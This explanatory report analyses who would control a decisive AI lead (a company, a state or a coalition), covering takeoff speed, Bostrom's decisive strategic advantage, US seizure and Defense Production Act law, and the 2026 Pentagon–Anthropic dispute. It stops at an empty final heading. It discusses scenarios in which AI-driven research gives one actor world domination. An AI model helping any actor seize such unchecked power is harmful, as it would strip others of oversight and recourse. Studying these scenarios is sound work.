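# Who would control a decisive AI lead: a company, a state or a coalition

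## What an AI lead is and what it means to control one

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches, and then far exceeds, human ability at nearly all mental work. If one project got far enough ahead of the rest, whoever controlled it might be able to dominate every other company and country. That could be the company that built the system, the government with legal power over that company, or a group of allied states that had agreed to share it. Writers on AI policy have argued over these options for more than a decade, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and how closely governments will watch it, and partly because they mean different things by "control".

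### Background

In this report, an AI company is a firm that trains the most capable models. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The computers are harder to get than the copy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, defines "compute" as the processing power and hardware needed to develop and run AI systems. In practice, this means specialized chips in very large data centers. An AI company that does not own enough chips rents them from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, and its weights are then stored on the provider's machines.

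A lead is the gap, in capability or in time, between the most advanced project and the next one. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. People take the shorter times seriously because of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. The present-day version is automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and judging AI experiments. If this made the leader's progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would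 equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the gap could keep widening for as long as the leader's systems were the better researchers.

### When a lead is decisive

Bostrom calls a lead of this size a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined it, as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, as an actor's technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could meet this definition without ever choosing to dominate the world.

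The bar for a decisive advantage is also high. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Nuclear-armed states, for example, can already destroy a great deal but have little ability to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy. Of the two, only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

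According to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 5* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, the project that gained a decisive lead would probably be well funded, and a head start of months might be enough. Governments might nationalize the project or bring it under international control. Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or runs it by order. Bostrom thought nationalization would depend on whether governments saw superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) coming. He expected intelligence agencies to start monitoring the groups working on it once prestigious scientists believed it was close. Any project that showed enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized".

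Bostrom thought monitoring would be easiest for projects that need a lot of physical capital, and harder for AI research, which he said required only a personal computer. But training the most advanced models now takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and a government can find a building full of those, so monitoring is easier than he expected. Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, objected to the passage's assumption that technology firms start out separate from the national security apparatus. If they are already closely tied to it, there may be no clear moment at which the state becomes involved.

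Many people doubt that any lead would be decisive. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into camps, and one of these, which they call the replacement doctrine, holds that AI will take over much human work without giving any actor the means to prevail over all the others. The reasons for doubt vary:

- Experiments take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models discovery as a search through untested hypotheses. Where the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent acting at random soon finds something productive, and superior intelligence speeds things up only 1.8 times. Where they are hard, intelligence helps more, but the same uncertainty that makes it useful also means that someone has to run the tests.
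- The leader may start too small. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The example was a team with a billion dollars. If it became a thousand times as productive it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have a modest fraction of world output.
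- Rivals can catch up or hit back. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) makes the case that a small lead is usually not enough when competitors have roughly similar abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers.

These doubts seem to me-too-fast stories what friction is to a physics problem: real, and of unknown size.

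They apply less to AI research, which runs on computers, than to turning its results into weapons and factories. Christiano's multiples have also shrunk, because the leading companies now spend far more than a billion dollars. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change that surprised most of the world would produce a decisive advantage.

Asking who would control a decisive AI lead assumes that someone would have one. That assumption affects the answer, because a lead is most likely to be decisive when takeoff is fast, and a fast takeoff leaves the least time for governments to pass laws or alliances to sign treaties.

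### Four kinds of control

A country can have a lead without any particular person in it having one. The same reading group debated whether the United States could have used its atomic monopoly in 1945 to dominate the world. Grace thought it plausible, but thought any small group inside the bomb effort would have found it hard to do the same. We can know that the United States had the bomb and still know little about who could have decided what to do with it.

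Saying that someone "has" an AI system hides the same difficulty. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, divides nationalization into custody, access, authority over release and final decision rights, and treats outright seizure as the far end of a continuum. A slightly different division works for companies and coalitions as well as states.

Ownership is a legal claim to a company's profits, usually with votes on who directs it. An owner's share of the votes can differ from their share of the profits. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an imaginary company with three classes of shares that all earn profits but carry one, ten or a thousand votes per share. Custody is physical possession of the model weights and the computers that run them. Direction is the power to decide what a company trains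 a system to do and what people then use it for. A veto is the power to stop training, release or use, but not to order anything else.

Suppose a company called Larkfield has built by far the world's most capable AI system. Its shareholders own the company, its chief executive directs the training, and the weights are on a cloud provider's servers. A ministry in Larkfield's home country can forbid the release of any model. Which of them has the lead?

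The shareholders would collect the profits and could replace the chief executive through the board. But they would first need to know that something was wrong, call a meeting and win a vote, which might take too long in a fast takeoff. The cloud provider could cut the power immediately. If it could get past any encryption protecting the weights, it could also run the model itself, in breach of its contract and probably of the law. It would still lack the researchers who know how to build the next model, unless the current model could do that work.

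The ministry's power to forbid releases is weaker than it looks, because Larkfield may not want to release anything. The company could keep its best system for internal use and have it do AI research, which would increase the company's lead without giving the ministry a product to refuse. Sarma and colleagues describe the general possibility that capabilities could improve very fast inside AI companies while the outside economy showed little sign of it. A veto over training or internal use would give the ministry more control, but only if it could find out what the company was doing.

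The chief executive comes closest to controlling the lead on an ordinary day, since nobody else can tell the system what to do. But the chief executive still needs the board to keep them in the job, the provider to keep the servers on, and the staff to carry out orders. So nobody at Larkfield controls the lead outright. This hardly matters while all four parties agree, but when they fall out, control depends on who can act fastest and whether anybody can override them.

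Unlike the others, the ministry has a government behind it, with police and courts. Force is a way to take one of the four kinds of control from somebody else, not a fifth kind. For example, officers who enter the data center gain custody, and a court order that installs a new manager transfers direction. Even then, the new holder may need the old one's staff to make the system do anything useful.

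### A company, a state or a coalition

The best reason to expect a company to control a decisive lead is that it would have direction from the start and might never have to hand it over. Someone has to decide what a powerful system should obey. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes the argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work: the obvious choice is the governing board of the project that builds it, which would then by default have ultimate control over that system and its successors. Speed favors the company too. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in a fast takeoff, so that more would depend on the values and competence of the individuals who held key positions at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that companies have stronger incentives than governments to select people who are technically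 competent and quick to adapt. There is also a historical argument, which *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* sets out: electricity, steel and computing were all vital to military power, and governments mostly remained customers. I would not lean on it here, however,

 because no electricity company could ever have overpowered the government it supplied.

The state's claim to control rests on law and force. The host government, which has legal power over the place where the company is based, can seize the company's assets if it cannot buy them. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much likelier to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. A government can also exert control without confiscation. Bostrom lists what the United States already does with its private weapons makers: it is their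 main customer, grants or withholds security clearances, places its own staff in their plants, and can order them to put government contracts first. Soft nationalization means that a government gradually gains more of this power to direct and veto what a company does, while the company stays in private hands. Barnett and Scher expect governments to involve themselves more as AI gains military and economic importance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts it more bluntly in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness: "No startup can handle superintelligence." All this assumes that the government notices in time and that the company cannot yet resist.

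A coalition is two or more states that share an AI project, its compute or the right to decide on its use. The strongest argument for one is that a single state may not have everything it needs. Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, and Bostrom notes that a country hosting a foreign company's data centers could seize them as a last resort. Allies with this kind of control have bargaining power. Sharing a project also gives them less reason to sabotage it, and gives the leader a wider margin over everyone outside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a strong lead for the United States and its allies would let them slow down during the period of fastest change. Bostrom points out that international bodies are often slow, that none is known to run a leading AI project, and that one with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep its secrets. A coalition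 of a few close allies would have less trouble with each of these problems, but the difficulty would still be forming it before the takeoff began.

Each of these arguments relies on a different kind of control. The company starts with direction, the host government has a veto and the means to take more control, and a coalition's members may have custody of parts that the leader cannot do without. Each case that follows, from a seizure of steel mills in 1952 to data centers in Abu Dhabi, can be tested by asking which of the four kinds of control (ownership, custody, direction or veto) changed hands.

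## Truman's steel seizure and the legal limits on taking over an AI company

In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the steel mills in the United States, and less than two months later the Supreme Court made him give them back. A court would start with that ruling, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, if a president tried to take over an AI company without asking Congress.

### The steel seizure

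The United States was fighting in Korea and needed steel for weapons. The steelworkers' contract had expired at the end of 1951, and in March 1952 a federal wage board recommended a raise that the companies refused to pay unless the government let them charge more for steel. The union called a strike for April 9. On the evening of April 8, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and manage the plants for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

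The shareholders kept their ownership. The government now had custody of the mills and the authority to direct them, though in practice the same managers kept running the furnaces. Sawyer's most important new power was to set the workers' pay.

The companies went to court at once. A district judge ruled against the seizure on April 29, an appeals court suspended the ruling, and on June 2 the Supreme Court decided for the companies by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman's power to give the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants during labor disputes. Black also wrote that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take over factories at home to keep them producing. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike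 for more than seven weeks.

Two statutes at the time allowed Truman to seize property under certain conditions, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met them. The lawyers called the procedure in one of the statutes, Title II of the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. A president facing a fast takeoff would probably feel the same way about any procedure that took weeks.

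A court might rule against an illegal seizure of an AI company too late to reverse it. The government held the steel mills for 55 days. A steel company can recover from that, but in the same time an AI company whose systems were doing its research might lose its lead, or the government might use those systems to do something irreversible. Officials could also return the company's buildings but keep a copy of the model's weights. A judge could order them to delete the copy, but it would be hard to check that they had.

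### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done about the subject, and he described three situations.

In the first, Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, and the president's power is at its greatest. Suppose Congress passed a law allowing the president to take over any company whose AI crossed a threshold of danger. The company could argue that its system had not crossed the threshold, or that the law was unconstitutional, but the takeover would probably stand, and the company could then dispute only how much the government owed it.

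In Jackson's second category, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. He called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome was likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. A president's order that an AI company stop a training run for 30 days might fall in this zone if no statute addressed training runs. Judges would have little to base a ruling on except how serious the danger looked.

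In the third, the president acts against the will of Congress, and presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize property and Truman had gone around them. A president who sent officers to take over an AI company on his own authority would probably be here too. Congress once gave the president a broad power to requisition property but let it expire in 1953, and has since renewed other parts of the same Act dozens of times without restoring that power.

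The government could argue that Congress does not forbid a power merely by letting it expire. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let a president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute specifically authorized it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The government could also argue that Jackson allowed presidents more room against foreign enemies than in running the economy at home, and that an AI lead over China looks more like foreign policy than a wage dispute does. The company would still have the better case, because Truman also acted during a war, when soldiers needed the steel, and the Court ruled against him.

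### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The Act originally had seven titles, but Congress renewed only three of them in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It gave up the powers to requisition property (Title II), set wages and prices (Title IV), settle labor disputes (Title V) and control consumer and real estate loans (Title VI). Of these, only Title II could have given a president custody of a data center. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully, but it no longer contains the powers that would be most useful to such a president.

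Title I of the Defense Production Act, on priorities and allocations, lets the president require a business to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. An AI company might have to serve the military before its paying customers. The government would direct only some of what the company supplies, without taking ownership or custody. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. An official can issue an order in a day, and the company normally has two or three weeks to accept it or give a lawful reason for refusing. The company could also sue, arguing that the president had not made these findings or that the government was demanding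 something the company did not sell. The latter question came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

Title III funds companies that expand production the military needs, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. A company can decline by not applying. The government gains influence through the terms it attaches, and sometimes takes a share of ownership. Most of the sums are small by AI standards. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. The fund behind Title III can carry over no more than $750 million a year in uncommitted money, which is less than a thousandth of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, but even that would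 buy less than 4 percent of OpenAI.

Title VII lets the president demand information from businesses, arrange agreements between competitors that might otherwise break antitrust law, and block foreign takeovers of American companies, which is a veto over who can become an owner. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make AI companies report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Access to information is not one of the four kinds of control, but a veto over training depends on it.

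Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. By February 2026, Congress had renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and had let the Act lapse at least twice in 40 years, for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The current expiry date is December 11, 2026. Congress moved it from September 30 with one sentence in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026), which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

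On November 30 Congress still had no replacement for that law. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a senator who expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress again included a sentence extending it. If the Act lapsed, the president would lose the powers in Title I and Title III until Congress renewed them. The powers over foreign takeovers and agreements between competitors would continue, because they have no expiry date.

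### Other emergency and secrecy laws

The other statute that Truman could have used is still in force. Under a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a law mainly about the draft, the president can order a company to supply articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the company refuses, the president can immediately take possession of its plant and run it, paying a fair rent. The government would not own the plant, but it could control it within days of a refusal. This is the nearest thing a president has today to a power to seize an AI company, and using it would put him in Jackson's first category if he met the conditions. The company would ask a judge to block the order, arguing that a model is not an "article" or "material", or that Congress never authorized buying it exclusively for the military. No court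 has decided either point for AI.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 can be used faster but has a narrower scope. A president who declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest. An order can take effect as soon as it is signed. It could freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI company or cut off the company's foreign customers, much as export controls can block what leaves the country. The act does not let a president run a company owned by Americans. The government can take title to foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

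Companies have beaten orders under this law. In 2020 two federal judges stopped President Trump from using it to shut down the video app TikTok, partly because Congress had exempted "informational materials". An AI company could argue that the exemption covers a model's output, and perhaps its weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the justices will not read large new powers into the law's general wording.

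The secrecy laws control what people can publish. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency advises that publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it. An applicant can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. But the process starts with a patent application, and an AI company that keeps its weights and training methods as trade secrets never has to file one. A company that did file could still use the invention itself, because the order would only restrict disclosure.

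The Atomic Energy Act goes further because it needs no application. Information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It got a court order within weeks but dropped the case six months later, after others published similar material. A model that could produce a workable bomb design might fall under the same rules, and the government could ask a judge to forbid its release. The company would argue that it could remove that ability, or that the order violated its freedom of speech. The Act doesn't cover AI that is dangerous for other reasons, though Congress could write a similar law that did.

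Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war to close facilities for wire communication or have the government use them. Cutting a data center's network connections would stop a company from serving its customers, giving the government a strong veto over use. Taking over the facility would give it custody as well. A proclamation takes effect at once, but the company could argue that a building full of AI chips is a computer, not a communications facility. That argument would be harder to make about the cables.

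### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This normally means fair market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court has ruled that trade secrets can count as property, so taking a company's model weights might require payment even if the government left its buildings alone.

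If the government took all of OpenAI and a court accepted the March 2026 valuation as its market value, the government would owe $852 billion, or about $2,500 for every person in the United States. A 51 percent stake would cost about $435 billion if the court added nothing for the value of control. If the government paid for the whole company two years after taking it, simple interest at 4 percent a year would add $68 billion.

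Taking over the company temporarily would be cheaper than taking it permanently. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government owed the owners rent for the plant and compensation for the customers they had lost. If a court set a fair annual rent for OpenAI at 10 percent of its value, six months would cost about $43 billion, before any payment for lost customers.

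A government might not have to compensate an AI company for vetoing its decisions. When the US government seized coal mines in 1943 to end a strike, the Supreme Court held that the seizure was a taking and that the government owed one owner for its losses. But when officials ordered gold mines to close during the same war so that their workers and equipment could go elsewhere, the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had neither occupied the mines nor used them. An order forbidding an AI company to release a model looks more like the second case, so a government has a financial reason to prefer a veto to ownership.

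The price probably would not stop a president who believed a decisive lead was at stake. Compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains, and the power to dominate every other country would be worth far more to a government than $852 billion. The government can also take the property first and argue about the price afterwards. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas used the duty to pay as an argument against the seizure. He reasoned that only Congress can raise money, so only Congress can authorize a taking that commits the country to spend it. His argument is weaker in practice since 1956, when a standing federal fund began paying court judgments against the government without a new vote each time. For a sum this large, though, a court might well ask whether Congress had agreed to the spending.

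### Seizures that Congress authorized

Earlier presidents took over much larger parts of the economy with permission from Congress. In 1916 Congress gave the president power to take control of transport systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it in December 1917, when the railroads were too congested to move war supplies, and put his treasury secretary in charge of them. In March 1918 Congress set each railroad's yearly payment at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The companies kept ownership of their lines and regained control of them in March 1920. The same formula would pay OpenAI nothing, because it has been losing money. Nearly all of its market value comes from what investors expect it to earn later.

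Congress authorized the seizure of the telephone and telegraph companies next, on July 16, 1918, and Wilson took them over by a proclamation dated six days later. So a lawful seizure can be quick if Congress already agrees that one is necessary. In 1918 the country had been at war for more than a year, and Congress had the railroad seizure as a model. Congress would have neither advantage if an AI company's systems started improving themselves, whether or not the company announced it.

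In 1943 Congress again authorized seizures, this time of plants where strikes threatened war production. Truman used this power, but Congress let it expire after the war, so he no longer had it when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that mentions nationalization by name, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, require companies to hand over information about their most advanced systems on request, including the weights, and fine a company at least $1 million a day for deploying a system in violation of the act. The program would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.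 The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee.

Even if it became law, the bill would not authorize a president to nationalize anything. It asks officials for options and leaves the choice to Congress. A president who seized a company while those options were still under discussion might be in a weaker position than if the bill had never passed, because the company could argue that Congress had reserved the decision for itself. The demand for weights could matter more, because a department that held copies would have a form of custody and would already have what is hardest to obtain quickly.

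The main 2026 bill on emergency production powers, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (H.R. 7688, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would narrow those powers. It would extend the Act to September 2031 but let a president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents can easily declare national emergencies, so this limit might add only a formality. But a president who used Title I without a declaration would be violating a condition Congress had just set, and would fall into Jackson's third category. The bill would also set terms for buying shares in companies. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel has proposed its own limits on the Pentagon's stakes.

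A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to none in April, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. H.R. 7688 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will both expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first.

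## The Pentagon's 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, three days to drop two limits on how the military could use them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. When Anthropic refused, he instead banned the company as a security risk.

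### From the January directive to the courts

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

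That fall the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. They had 180 days to do so, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

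Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

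The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from the department's systems within 180 days. The California court dates that order March 5, while the D.C. Circuit dates it March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

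Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one (No. 26-1049).

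Neither case is over. The government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

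### What Title I could have compelled

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how far Title I of the act applies to an AI company. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed a range of possibilities, from a routine one to others that are progressively harder to defend.

The routine part is priority for government orders, which the government often uses for defense purchases, including software. This would have given Hegseth nothing he wanted, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms.

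The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But they also let the department override both exceptions.

The allocation power goes further, letting the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. The government used it to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but has hardly used it since the 1950s except to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The power might let a president assign Claude, as a service, to the military on the condition that Anthropic's limits did not apply. Because data centers are facilities, a president could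 also try to reserve part of an AI company's compute.

The last possibility is forced retraining, in which the government would order Anthropic to train a version of Claude without the refusals the company had trained into it. That would give the state full control of the model.

Much of this depends on whether Claude without usage limits is the same product or a new one. The government would say it is the same because only the contract changes, not the weights or capabilities. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the Act doesn't clearly let a president order a company to make something it doesn't sell. Some federal agencies have claimed that power, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks Congress would have needed to state it plainly. The Supreme Court's February ruling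 on tariffs would also help Anthropic.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government on this point. Anthropic later strengthened the government's position by stating in evidence to Lin's court that its limits on military use were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. This helped to show that Anthropic was not a saboteur, but it would make it harder for the company to argue later that the limits are part of the product.

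Anthropic would have a better case against retraining, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority the FBI wanted. The Defense Production Act does let the government compel production, so the government would have a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple. A judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Anthropic could also argue that its training decisions are a form of speech, a question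 the courts have not settled.

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not have to win any of these arguments. The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received an order would probably obey under protest while asking a judge to block it. If the threat was frightening enough, the company might give in before there was an order to challenge. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

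The threat did not work on Anthropic, but its effect on other companies is harder to know. The day after the ban, OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon and said it contained three limits of its own, including ones on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", with limits tied to laws and policies that the government can change.

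### Whether a supplier should have a say

The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over the two prohibited uses, though it did not claim to need them. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company is free to criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses.

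That deserves to be taken seriously, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work and that nobody will raise a contractual objection halfway through. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. But even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation was illegal, accepted that a supplier able to restrict uses during an operation could be a single point of failure.

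Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It refused autonomous weapons mainly because, after training and testing Claude, it did not think the model was reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

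The Pentagon's argument justifies refusing to sign a contract that contains limits. It is a much weaker justification for forbidding a company such as Boeing to use Claude for payroll, which Hegseth's post did if read literally. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because the company responded to outdated surveillance law with a rule it wrote itself. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI and that the dispute arose because it had not done so.

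### What Anthropic can do once the model is delivered

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic responded with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against those statements.

Anthropic hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see users' prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt the model. Anthropic also cannot secretly change the model through an update, because replacing the model means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

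On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. By March 24 he had dropped that claim and was warning instead about what the company might put into future versions of Claude. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The "veto power" that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize was weaker than either side's public statements suggested. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all. It could then have sued for breach of contract or withheld its next model. Anthropic influenced the delivered copy mainly through training, because Claude would still refuse on a classified network what it had learned to refuse. This influence through training mattered a great deal to the D.C. Circuit.

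### Why the two courts disagreed

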